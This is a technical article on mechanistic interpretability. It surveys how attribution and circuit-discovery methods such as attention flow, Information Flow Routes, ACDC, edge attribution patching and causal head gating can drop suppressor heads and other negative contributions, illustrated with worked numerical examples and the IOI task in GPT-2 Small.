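Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from the source to the answer position. A pipe can be empty, but it can't reduce what other pipes deliver, so a negative capacity has no meaning in this calculation.

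Deleting a connection from this network while keeping the other weights fixed can lower a token's rollout or flow score or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Neither method can therefore represent a negative connection, even when the model has one.

Jin and colleagues report that both methods are still routinely used to visualise which tokens a model attends to, and a version of attention flow that adds gradients appeared in 2025. In left-to-right models, both methods tend to favour early tokens, because more routes lead from them to the answer. In a 28-layer model, 28 routes lead from the token just before the answer position, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. In 383 of 384 test prompts for the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. Abnar and Zuidema had expected such a bias and suggested correcting for it, but Jin and colleagues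 tested only the uncorrected versions.

### Vector norms and positive relevance

A head can attend strongly to a token and write almost nothing from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 to measure the length of the vector that the head writes:

‖A(i,j) · W_OV · x(j)‖

A score based on the norm of a head's output takes W_OV into account but discards the output's direction. Reversing the sign of W_OV would turn a head that copies names into one that suppresses them, without changing any norm. Taking the norm of a gradient also discards its sign.

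Vector norms remain in use as a baseline and as connection weights, including in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, compared norms with a signed score, the change each source word makes to the translated word's logit, in a German–English translation model. They used each method to match translated words to source words and checked the matches against human annotations of 508 sentence pairs. The error rate was 48.6 percent for attention weights, 41.4 percent for vector norms and 26.0 percent for the signed score. The signed score also differs from the norm in measuring the effect on a particular word, so the improvement may come from that rather than from the sign.

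Relevance propagation starts with the answer's score and passes it backward through the network, dividing each component's relevance among its inputs. Transformer versions date from at least 2021. Some versions keep negative relevance, while others replace each relevance r with

r⁺ = max(r, 0)

When a method clips negative scores to zero at every step, a suppressor of the answer receives zero. Components that act only through the suppressor also receive zero, because no relevance is left to pass further back. An early head that helps the answer only by weakening a suppressor therefore scores zero, even though its effect is positive.

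### Information Flow Routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) presents a method that scores each vector by comparing it with the sum it helps to form, but these scores can't be negative either. The method starts at the final residual stream and works backward. At each node, it scores the vectors that the model added up to form the node: the incoming residual stream, the MLP's output, and each head's output from each source position. It keeps the vectors that score above a threshold and repeats the procedure for the nodes they came from.

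The method scores a vector z by its proximity to the node's sum y:

proximity(z, y) = max(−‖z − y‖ + ‖y‖, 0)

The norm is the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. A vector's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all vectors at the node.

Suppose y = (3, 0) is the sum of z₁ = (4, 0) and z₂ = (−1, 0).

| Vector | Distance from y | ‖y‖ minus distance | Proximity | Importance |
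|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = (4, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| z₂ = (−1, 0) | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0% |

z₂ cancelled a quarter of what z₁ wrote, but the graph shows only z₁. The value before clipping, −1, would have revealed the opposition.

Stronger cancellation can also give a score of zero to the vector that contributed most. Suppose the same sum (3, 0) consists of (7, 0), (−5, 0) and (1, 0). The first vector's distance from the sum is 4, which exceeds the sum's length of 3, so its proximity is zero. The second also gets zero, and the smallest vector receives all the importance. Ferrando and Voita note that the method ignores vectors this far from the sum. Real streams have hundreds of coordinates, and agreement in some can offset opposition in others before the clipping, so a vector that opposes part of the sum won't always score zero.

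A suppressor that isn't clipped still gets a positive score, because proximity measures how much a vector resembles the node and doesn't depend on the answer's unembedding vector. Suppose the final stream is y = (4, 3), the sum of z₁ = (4, 0) and z₂ = (0, 3), and the answer's unembedding vector is (1, −1). Ignoring normalisation, z₁ adds 4 to the answer's logit and z₂ subtracts 3. Their proximities are 4 and 3, so z₂ receives 43 percent of the importance. It would receive the same 43 percent if the unembedding vector were (1, 1), even though it would then add 3 to the logit.

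When Ferrando and Voita applied the method to IOI in GPT-2 Small, the routes consisted largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. The routes also contained several heads outside that circuit that were nearly always active. Comparing IOI with sentences containing three different names removed these general-purpose heads. Ferrando and Voita report how often each head appears in the routes. Comparing these frequencies between two sets of prompts can show that a head matters more in IOI, but not whether it helps or hurts the answer there.

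Tufanov and colleagues' viewer partly restores the sign. It uses Information Flow Routes to select the important connections and MLP layers, then lets the user choose a head or neuron and see which tokens its output promotes and suppresses. In OPT-125m, for example, it shows neurons in an MLP layer that suppress the current input token. But the unsigned score determines which connections the graph displays, so a user who follows the graph may never inspect a suppressor that scored zero.

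### Following a sign along a path

In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the influence of paths using derivatives, which can be negative. The derivative between two connected nodes measures how a small change in the first affects the second, and the product of the derivatives along a path is its influence on the output. If each node holds a single number, a path with derivatives of 2 and −3 has an influence of −6, while one with −2 and −3 has an influence of +6. The second path correctly counts as helping the answer, because its first node weakens a node that suppresses the answer.

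BERT has too many paths to examine individually, so the method uses a greedy search. It starts with the set of all paths from an input word to the output, then adds one node per layer, each time choosing the node that keeps the most influence. The output is the correct word's logit minus a wrong word's. If an input word's total influence on this difference is negative, the search selects for the most negative pattern instead of the most positive one. The method averages the derivatives over inputs between a neutral baseline embedding and the actual one, so the sign depends on the baseline, as it does in an ablation.

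They tested this on sentences such as "the farmer that the parents love [is/are] happy", where the verb must agree with "farmer". In the examples they show, the subject had a positive influence on the correct verb and the intervening noun had a negative one. Patterns built from attention weights didn't distinguish the two. In sentiment analysis, the word "not" in "not bad" had a negative influence on the correct positive label, while "bad" interacted with "not" in an internal layer and had a large positive influence.

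To check the patterns, Lu and colleagues kept only the internal representations that lay on the patterns of positively influential words and set the others to zero. The reduced model reached 96 to 100 percent accuracy on seven tasks, compared with 47 to 65 percent for patterns of the same size built from attention weights. On gender agreement of words such as "himself", the reduced model scored 99 percent and the full model 73 percent, possibly because the zeroing removed influences that had favoured the wrong answer. However, the researchers used the correct answer to decide which words counted as positive, so the higher score doesn't show that the full model would be better without the zeroed representations.

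The search can miss a word's opposing effects. If a word's paths contribute +6 and −4, its total influence is +2, so the search follows only the positive influence. The negative path could be one of the strongest in the model and still not appear in the result.

ALTI-Logit, the signed method behind the translation result, uses logits instead of derivatives. Ferrando and colleagues first calculate each head's direct logit attribution, split by source position. In an IOI sentence where Yvette gives a banana to Angie, the name movers, L10H7 and L11H10 all read Angie's name. The name movers raise the logit difference between Angie and Yvette, while L10H7 and L11H10 lower it. Layers and heads are numbered from 1 in the paper, so these last two heads appear there as L11 H8 and L12 H11, and "L10 H7" there refers to the name mover L9H6.

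By the later layers, each position contains information from several input words. ALTI-Logit therefore assigns the logit changes to the original words according to their shares in each position. In one illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" has a share of one half in the first position and one quarter in the second, so "upon" receives 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6. If the second position subtracted 4 instead, "upon" would receive 10 · ½ − 4 · ¼ = 4.

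ALTI-Logit's shares come from the same proximity-based approach that Information Flow Routes later adopted, and they aren't negative. The sign of a score therefore comes only from the last step, where a position affects the logits. Suppose the part of the first position that comes from "upon" subtracts 2 from the logit and the rest adds 12. ALTI-Logit still credits "upon" with half of the total of 10, which is +5.

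In tests by Ferrando and colleagues, ALTI-Logit was generally better than gradient and word-deletion methods at identifying the words that determine the correct grammatical form. They sorted the words from highest score to lowest and recorded the rank of the first relevant word. This tests whether supporting words come first, but it is only weak evidence of whether the negative scores are correct.

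### How much cancels

How much these losses matter depends on how much of a model's computation cancels. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) calculated the direct contribution of every MLP neuron and attention channel. An attention channel is one of the 64 coordinates of a head's output before it enters the residual stream. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net contribution. In the main model, which Oskin trained using the GPT-2 Small architecture, the ratio was twenty.

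If the contributions against the correct answer are twenty times the net contribution, a net of 1 consists of 21 in favour and 20 against. The number of top-ranked components needed to reach 90 percent of the total then depends heavily on which total is used.

| Total used for the 90 percent | Its value in the example | Median number of components |
|---|---|---|
| Net contribution | 1 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 21 | 11,974 |
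| Sum of magnitudes | 41 | 23,971 |

The last column comes from 115 predictions by the main model, which has 46,080 components. Oskin argues that the two larger counts, which follow common conventions, are wrong because they treat cancelled contributions as part of the explanation. In twelve models that others had trained, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, counting magnitudes also gave numbers roughly 100 to 1,000 times the net count. Oskin excluded the Pythia family, whose attention and MLP layers work in parallel.

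An ablation test supports ranking components by signed contribution rather than magnitude. Oskin removed the 16 highest-ranked components and divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in the other logits. The ratio was 5.1 for the signed ranking and 2.9 for the magnitude ranking. Ranking by magnitude also selects large suppressors, and removing them can raise the predicted token's logit.

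Keeping the sign makes the count smaller but still leaves out suppressors. The 53 components are those with the largest positive contributions, counted until their sum reaches 90 percent of the net total. A component with a contribution of −2 would lower that total but would not be among the 53. Oskin regards most of the opposing contributions as overhead from moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised, rather than as a rival circuit. In support of this, a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for about 74 percent of what a layer adds in the main model.

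Oskin also looked for components that suppress a specific competing token. The test used 100 pairs of contexts for each of six models. The contexts in each pair shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. Removing the eight strongest suppressors of the competing token made it the top prediction in 8 to 26 percent of pairs, but doing the same for any other token would have had a similar effect. Oskin concludes that the models have no circuits dedicated to suppressing a particular token.

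This doesn't rule out copy suppression. Copy suppression requires the suppressed token to occur in the context, but the losing token in these pairs need not. The tests also mostly measure whether the top prediction changes, so they would miss suppression like L10H7's in IOI, which leaves the top prediction unchanged. It may be reasonable on average to treat the opposing contributions as overhead, but that isn't evidence that every large negative contribution is overhead.

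### Can a single best route have a sign?

Adding up all the routes mixes helpful and harmful ones, so one might hope that following a single route would preserve the sign. RIFT, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, scores a token by its best route to the answer position. It uses the same connection weights as rollout and defines a connection's resistance as 1/c. A route's resistance is the sum over its connections, and the token's score is

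RIFT = 1 / (lowest resistance of any route)

Every resistance is positive, so the score is too. A connection with a weight of 0.05 has a resistance of 20 whether the heads behind it copy the token or suppress it. Deleting a connection can remove the best route but can't create a better one, so RIFT, like attention flow, can't represent a negative connection. The calculation also uses only the answer's position, not the answer itself.

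Jin and colleagues tested RIFT on 576 prompts with four models of up to 4 billion parameters. They replaced tokens in the prompt and measured the change in the answer's lead over another token or, for questions about Wikipedia passages, in the answer's log probability. RIFT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the size of the change, and RIFT outperformed rollout and attention flow on all nine datasets. The correlation with the signed change was only 0.29 to 0.47. It was probably still positive because most of the influential tokens in these retrieval tasks support the answer. On prompts with strong distractors, a high score would be a less reliable sign of support.

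A researcher could add a sign to the scores afterward. In 94 to 100 percent of prompts, the best route for the token that contained the answer moved between positions only once. Splitting the heads' direct logit attribution at that step by source position would show whether reading the token made them raise or lower the answer's logit. The heads at that step could have opposite effects, however, and the split would miss effects that pass through later components. It would also miss a suppressor on the second-best route. In IOI, for example, Mary's name reaches the last position through name movers in layers 9 and 10 and through negative heads in layers 10 and 11, but RIFT would normally select only one of these layers.

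### What unsigned scores are good for

Unsigned scores show where information travels. An auditor who wants to know whether an answer depended on a retrieved document needs to find the influential passages, whether they raised or lowered the answer's logit. Signed effects can cancel, so a passage that raises the logit by one route and lowers it equally by another has a net effect of zero. A score of the amount that passes along each route can still show that the model used the passage.

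An attribution score that cannot be negative can also include components that don't write toward the answer themselves. S-inhibition heads have a direct logit attribution of about zero, but a method that traces each node's inputs may still reach them. However, Information Flow Routes treats attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't score a head for changing where a later head attends.

Ferrando and Voita give practical reasons for choosing their method over activation patching. It doesn't need a matching corrupted prompt, so it works on any prompt. Because the method doesn't change the model's activations, self-repair can't distort its scores. It also needs only one forward pass. For 50 IOI examples, it took 5 seconds, compared with the 8 minutes they cite for an automated patching search.

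The method doesn't need a corrupted prompt, which can also prevent a misleading comparison. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. An earlier patching study used prompts whose starting year ended in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for those prompts too, since the model still had to choose a number above 01. The heads became less important when the starting year ended in 00. Patching measures only the effect of what differs between two prompts, so it can understate the importance of a component that the model uses for both.

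These advantages make unsigned scores useful for choosing which components to examine in a large model. They are a poor first step in a search for negative connections, because clipping can remove a suppressor before anyone checks its sign. Ferrando and Voita's formula calculates a negative value for vectors that oppose a node, so reporting that value before clipping would show where cancellation occurs. Finding out whether the cancellation helped or hurt the answer would still require measuring its effect on the logits.

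## How signed methods still lose negative components

Activation patching and its gradient-based approximations measure a component's effect on the answer as a positive or negative number. But automated searches built on these methods often produce circuits without the heads that lower the correct answer's logit. Researchers can lose the sign when they choose a metric, search for a circuit, rank the scores or test the finished circuit.

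### The floor under probability

In denoising, restoring a suppressor's clean output makes the answer less likely, so the suppressor's score should be negative. But if the metric is probability, the drop can't exceed the answer's probability in the corrupted run.

Zhang and Nanda encountered this limit with L11H10, one of the two heads that suppress the correct name in IOI. After they swapped a name in the prompt, GPT-2 Small gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no head could score below −0.03. Across all heads, the mean score was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so their two-standard-deviation cutoff for suppressors was −0.027. L11H10 scored −0.022, which did not reach the cutoff. They detected the other head, L10H7, using probability, and both heads using the logit difference on the same prompts.

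When the probability starts at 0.03, a helper can get a much larger score than a suppressor. A suppressor that cuts the probability to 0.003 lowers the log odds by about 2.3 and scores −0.027. A helper that raises the log odds by the same amount lifts the probability to 0.24 and scores +0.21, which is almost eight times as large in magnitude.

The size of the problem depends on the corruption. With Gaussian noise, the answer kept an average probability of 0.13, and the probability metric detected both negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and the metric detected neither head. The logit difference still detected both. A corruption that removes more of the relevant information therefore makes suppressors harder to detect with probability, which is why Zhang and Nanda generally advise against using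 it.

Noising has the opposite limit, because removing a suppressor raises the right answer's probability, which can't exceed 1. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, removing a component can add at most 0.02. This matters little in IOI, where the model gives Mary an average probability of 0.49.

KL divergence also detected both negative heads after the name swap, although a divergence is never negative. Zhang and Nanda measure how far the corrupted and patched runs each diverge from the clean run, then subtract the patched run's divergence from the corrupted run's. Restoring a suppressor moves the output further from the clean run, so the score is negative. Ablating a component in a normal run can't produce a negative score, because the divergence starts at zero and can only rise.

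### A search that prunes suppressors

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits. It starts with all of a model's connections and works backward from the output:

1. At each component, replace the value that arrives through one connection with its value from a corrupted prompt.
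2. Measure how much this worsens the chosen metric.
3. If the metric worsens by less than a threshold τ, cut the connection for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.

If the aim is a high logit difference, ACDC cuts a connection whenever

logit difference before − logit difference after < τ

If cutting the connection from L10H7 to the logits raises the logit difference from 3.5 to 4, the drop in logit difference is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. This is less than any positive threshold, so ACDC cuts the connection. With a lower positive threshold, ACDC keeps connections that contribute less to the logit difference, but it still cuts any connection whose removal raises it. This is consistent with Conmy and colleagues' finding that maximising the logit difference in IOI did not recover the negative heads at any threshold.

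The resulting circuits can also have a much higher logit difference than the full model. Conmy and colleagues optimised the logit difference and found some small IOI circuits with values above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. A circuit can only exceed the model by leaving out connections that together lower the logit difference.

With KL divergence, ACDC cuts a connection if the cut increases the divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's by less than a threshold, τ. Removing a strong suppressor changes the output as much as removing a strong helper, so the algorithm can keep both. However, it kept the negative heads only at low thresholds. The main IOI run, at τ = 0.0575, found nine heads. All nine were in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but neither negative head was among them. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC found both negative heads, but the circuit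 had 443 of the model's 32,923 connections and included many heads outside the manual circuit, such as L9H2 and L11H11. Some of these heads may belong there, since Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the manual circuit isn't a fully reliable standard.

One likely reason for the low threshold is that KL divergence shrinks quickly as effects get smaller. If a removal changes the logit of a token with probability p by a small amount k, the divergence is about

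½ · p(1 − p) · k²

For a token with a probability of 0.5, a logit change of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.03, which is below the main run's threshold, and a change of 0.25 gives less than 0.01. The formula applies equally to helpers, so a threshold low enough to keep moderate suppressors also keeps many weak connections of other kinds. The divergence doesn't show which connections are negative, so a researcher would have to measure the sign of each one separately.

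Conmy and colleagues tried two other rules with the logit difference. One cuts a connection if doing so doesn't move the circuit's logit difference much further from the model's. Whether this rule keeps suppressors depends on the circuit's logit difference at that point in the search. If it is too low, removing a suppressor brings it closer to the model's, so ACDC cuts the suppressor. If it is too high, ACDC cuts helpers. In one run, the circuit's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, above and below the target of 3.55, so the result depended heavily on the order in which the algorithm tested the connections.

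The other rule keeps any connection whose removal changes the logit difference by at least τ in either direction. This should keep strong suppressors, but it matched the manual IOI circuit even less closely than maximising the logit difference did.

Conmy and colleagues found that Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over components by gradient descent, also tends to miss the negative heads. They attribute this to relying on a single metric and call for algorithms that find negative components even at high thresholds.

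### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC has to run the model separately for each connection. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies this to connections under the name edge attribution patching. The score for the connection from component u to component v is

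score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · ∂M/∂x_v

Here z_u is u's output on the clean prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, x_v is v's input, and M is the metric. The gradient ∂M/∂x_v gives the rate at which the metric changes with each coordinate of v's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, a change in u's output changes v's input by the same amount.

For example, if u's output changes by (1, 2) between the two prompts and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The connection lowers the metric, and the estimated removal effect is +1.5.

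Attribution patching can't use KL divergence from the normal run, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. The gradient there is zero, so every connection would get a score of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* therefore uses task metrics such as the logit difference, which preserve the sign of each connection's effect.

A gradient describes only small changes, however, and the estimate can have the wrong sign if the metric doesn't change in a straight line. Suppose that t moves a component's output from its corrupted value at t = 0 to its clean value at t = 1, and that the metric is

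M(t) = 4 · (t − 0.75)²

The metric is 0.25 with the clean output and 2.25 with the corrupted one, so removing the component raises it by 2. But the slope at t = 1 is +2, which makes the component look helpful.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over several steps between the two values. The slopes at t = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are −6, −4, −2, 0 and 2, and their average, −2, is the component's true contribution. The average is less reliable in the most common version, which moves the whole input in steps, because all components then change at once.

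### Ranking, averaging and unstable signs

Building a circuit from these scores means choosing which connections to keep. Edge attribution patching originally kept the k connections with the largest absolute scores. With scores of +4, +1 and −2 and k = 2, this keeps +4 and −2, but the absolute values don't distinguish the suppressor from the connection that helps. Ranking by signed score keeps +4 and +1 and leaves the suppressor out.

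If a circuit includes suppressors, researchers can identify them later. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how protein language models fill in a missing amino acid in a repeated segment. They ranked components, and then individual neurons, by absolute importance. They found that some of the important neurons activate within repeats and play an inhibitory role, while the induction heads promote the right amino acid.

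A connection's positive and negative effects can cancel before connections are ranked. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies edge attribution patching to a non-transformer language model, sums each connection's scores over all token positions and then averages them over prompts. A connection that contributes +0.9 at one position and −0.8 at another gets a total of only +0.1. If it contributes +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half, its average is zero. Taking the absolute value afterward can't recover the effects that canceled.

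Giving each position its own node in the graph prevents cancellation between positions. Conmy and colleagues encountered a related problem in a small model that completes Python documentation, where one head has different functions at two positions. Their graph didn't separate positions, so ACDC couldn't distinguish the two functions.

Another option is to take the absolute value on each prompt before averaging, as Michel and colleagues' head importance score does. This prevents cancellation between prompts but discards the sign. It also gives a positive score to a connection whose effect only fluctuates around zero. Reporting the signed average with the average magnitude would help detect such cases, because a large magnitude with a signed average near zero indicates either opposing effects or noise.

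A score's sign can also depend on which prompts are in the dataset. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recalculated the integrated-gradient scores on ten random samples drawn with replacement from each task's data. In GPT-2 Small on IOI, 9.1 percent of connections had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. For a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, the share was 6.5 percent. These figures exclude connections whose average score was practically zero.

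To filter out such connections, Nikankin and colleagues calculated a 95 percent interval for each score:

μ ± 1.96 · σ / √τ

Here μ is the mean of the score over the samples, σ is its standard deviation, and τ is the number of samples (ten). They kept a connection only if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold on the same side as its mean.

This filter is less strict than it looks because dividing by √τ narrows the interval with more samples, even though they all come from the same data. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the interval runs from about 0.26 to 1.74, although roughly a fifth of samples would give a negative score. Using σ without the division would better test whether the sign is stable.

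The selected connections also vary from run to run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models continuing a repeated sequence. The circuits contained different connections but appeared to perform the same computation, so a component's absence from one circuit is weak evidence that it plays no part in the task. The paper recommends keeping the connections that most runs select. This makes the result more stable but can't recover a suppressor that the search rule removes every time.

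### Circuits that score well without suppressors

A finished circuit can match the model's behaviour even if it leaves out suppressors. Wang and colleagues measured this agreement, called faithfulness, by comparing the average logit difference of their IOI circuit with that of GPT-2 Small. In the first version of their paper, the full circuit of 26 heads differed from the model's 3.56 by 0.46, while a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads differed by only 0.1.

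A simpler circuit can score better because the effects of the components it omits may cancel. Suppose helper A adds 3 to the logit difference, helper B adds 2 and suppressor S subtracts 2, for a total of 3. A circuit that contains only A also gives 3, so it has perfect faithfulness even though it omits B and the only suppressor, S.

Wang and colleagues didn't rely on faithfulness alone. Their completeness test removes a set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and asks whether the two still agree:

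|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference, and the result should be small for every set K in the circuit. If A, B and S act independently, the test doesn't reveal the missing parts, because removing A leaves 0 in the circuit and 2 − 2 = 0 in the model. But if S suppresses only what A promotes, as L10H7 partly does with the name movers, removing A also stops the suppression, which leaves 2 in the model and 0 in the circuit.

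The simpler IOI circuit did worse than the full circuit when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, because the model kept a much higher logit difference than the simpler circuit did. Backup heads taking over and negative heads suppressing less would both contribute to this gap, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. On the most damaging sets the researchers found, even the full circuit differed from the model by up to 3.09, and the simpler circuit differed by similar amounts. So the full circuit is more complete, but it still leaves out much of what happens when several heads are missing.

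Another problem arises if the evaluation tests more connections than the search selected. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component that sends at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. It can also bring back negative connections that the search had cut. If a component helps one later head and hinders another, the evaluation includes both effects even though the published circuit shows only one. Some duplicate token heads appear to have such opposing effects through the values and keys of the S-inhibition heads.

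### Two measures in the MIB benchmark

The MIB benchmark of 2025 tests circuits of many sizes instead of one. For each size, it calculates

f(C) = (M(C) − M(∅)) / (M(full) − M(∅))

where M(C) is the metric for the circuit, M(full) the metric for the full model, and M(∅) the metric with every component ablated. The full model therefore scores 1. MIB then summarises the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f over all sizes, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − f|, and lower is better.

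*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour. MIB accordingly ranks connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can nevertheless penalise a method for finding suppressors. A method that correctly gives a suppressor a large negative score adds it to the circuit early, which lowers f and increases the distance from the full model.

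For example, suppose the metric is zero with everything ablated, and four connections contribute +2.5, −2, +1.5 and +1 to it, so the full model's metric is 3.

| Connections in the circuit | f when added by absolute score | f when added by signed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of f (CPR) | 0.67 | 1.21 |
| Average of \|1 − f\| (CMD) | 0.33 | 0.29 |

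The absolute method correctly ranks the suppressor as the second most important connection, but the ranking that adds it last does better on both measures. Including a suppressor improves CMD only if it brings the circuit closer to the full model at a given size. With three connections, for example, replacing the +1 connection in the signed ranking's circuit with the suppressor lowers f from 1.67 to 0.67, so the distance from the full model falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

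Nikankin and colleagues also found that ranking by absolute score can select too many negative connections and make the circuit less faithful. They therefore reserved a minimum share of each circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores, then filled the rest by absolute score. On the validation data, this lowered CMD in three of six combinations of model and task, including from 0.0411 to 0.0221 for GPT-2 Small on IOI. On the test data, they combined it with a method that optimises the whole selection at once instead of choosing connections greedily, and CMD improved slightly in four of six combinations. They had to tune the share separately for each model and task, so it can't serve as a general estimate of how many connections are negative.

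CPR has a more obvious bias, since it rewards circuits that exceed the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues, using the standard greedy selection, report a CPR of 2.49 for GPT-2 Small on IOI and 5.62 for Gemma-2 2B. The full model scores 1 by definition, so circuits that average this high must leave out connections that together lower the metric. These scores are indirect evidence of negative contributions in both models, but they don't show which connections are responsible. Some of the excess may also come from combinations of activations that never occur in the normal model.

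Neither measure therefore shows whether a method finds suppressors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for instance, compares a newer attribution method with earlier ones on Llama 3.1 using only CMD. A low CMD means that a method's circuits behave like the model, but the example with A, B and S shows that a circuit can do this without containing any suppressor. A more direct test would be to check the scores against patching, by removing the connections with the most negative scores one at a time and counting how often the metric rises.

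### Learning which heads to switch off

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) describes a method that puts suppressors in their own category. The method multiplies each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, just before the matrix that writes the output to the residual stream. An optimiser adjusts all the gates together to improve performance on a task, while the model's weights stay fixed.

The researchers fit the gates twice, once with a penalty that pushes them toward 1, which gives the values G⁺, and once with a penalty that pushes them toward 0, which gives G⁻. If a head hardly affects the task, its gate moves in whichever direction the penalty pushes it. A useful head's gate stays near 1 even when the penalty pushes it toward 0, and a harmful head's gate stays near 0 even when the penalty pushes it toward 1.

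| Type of head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for this type | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ · (1 − G⁻) | No effect |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.05 and G⁻ = 0.02 has an interfering score of 0.95, and its other two scores are at most 0.05. If both gates are 0.5, the facilitating and interfering scores are both 0.5, so the method doesn't clearly classify the head.

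The optimiser adjusts all the gates together, so the result, including the labels, reflects interactions that separate ablations miss. If two heads can each do the same job, the penalty toward 0 may close one of them, and the method may label that head irrelevant even though the model normally uses it. The method may also label a weak suppressor irrelevant if opening its gate reduces the penalty by more than it harms performance.

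The labels describe a head's total effect on one task, compared with setting its output to zero. They don't distinguish a head that lowers the answer's logit from one that promotes a rival or misdirects a later head's attention. L10H7 would probably count as interfering on IOI, but it should count as facilitating on ordinary text, where it lowers the average loss. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), which uses the same categories to correct overconfident errors, calls the contributions of interfering heads harmful. That description holds for the task used to fit the gates, but a head's effect on other text needs a separate test before anyone switches it off.

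The gates also apply to whole heads. A head with a helpful connection to one component and a negative connection to another gets a single gate, so the method can find suppressive heads but not individual negative connections.

### Do most methods miss negative contributions?

The table compares the main kinds of methods, including the unsigned flow scores, which have no sign to lose.

| Method | Does the score have a sign? | Where the sign disappears |
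|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, rollout and flow | No | The calculation leaves out what the heads write |
| Vector norms | No | The norm discards the output's direction |
| Information Flow Routes | No | Clipping removes negative values, and the score doesn't refer to the answer |
| Direct logit attribution | Yes | Only if the researcher adds up magnitudes |
| Patching with logit difference | Yes | Only if opposite effects cancel in the average |
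| Denoising with probability | Yes | The floor at zero hides suppressors |
| Ablation with KL divergence | No | The divergence rises whichever way the answer moves |
| ACDC with logit difference | Yes, at each step | The search cuts any connection whose removal raises the metric |
| ACDC with KL divergence | No | The metric has no sign, and only low thresholds kept the negative heads in IOI |
| Edge attribution patching, with or without integrated gradients | Yes | Absolute ranking hides the sign, and signed ranking drops suppressors |
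| Causal head gating | Yes, as a label | Effects of different connections merge into one gate |

Attribution methods based on attention weights or vector norms miss negative contributions, as do searches that keep only what improves performance. But direct logit attribution, patching with the logit difference, and edge attribution patching all give suppressors negative scores, and causal head gating explicitly labels suppressive heads. Whether most attribution methods miss negative contributions depends on how one groups the variants, and nobody has counted how often researchers use each one.

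Conmy and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2023 that all existing methods for finding circuits systematically miss negative components, which is too broad. It was true of the IOI searches that maximised the logit difference. But their own comparison included Michel and colleagues' head importance score, which ranks components by magnitude and can therefore select a negative component, although it doesn't identify it as negative.

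Methods that measure effects on the answer usually lose negative components after calculating the score. Edge attribution patching, for example, already calculates a signed score for every connection, so sorting the scores from the most negative upward gives a list of candidate suppressors without extra model runs. Patching each candidate and measuring the logit difference can then check its sign.
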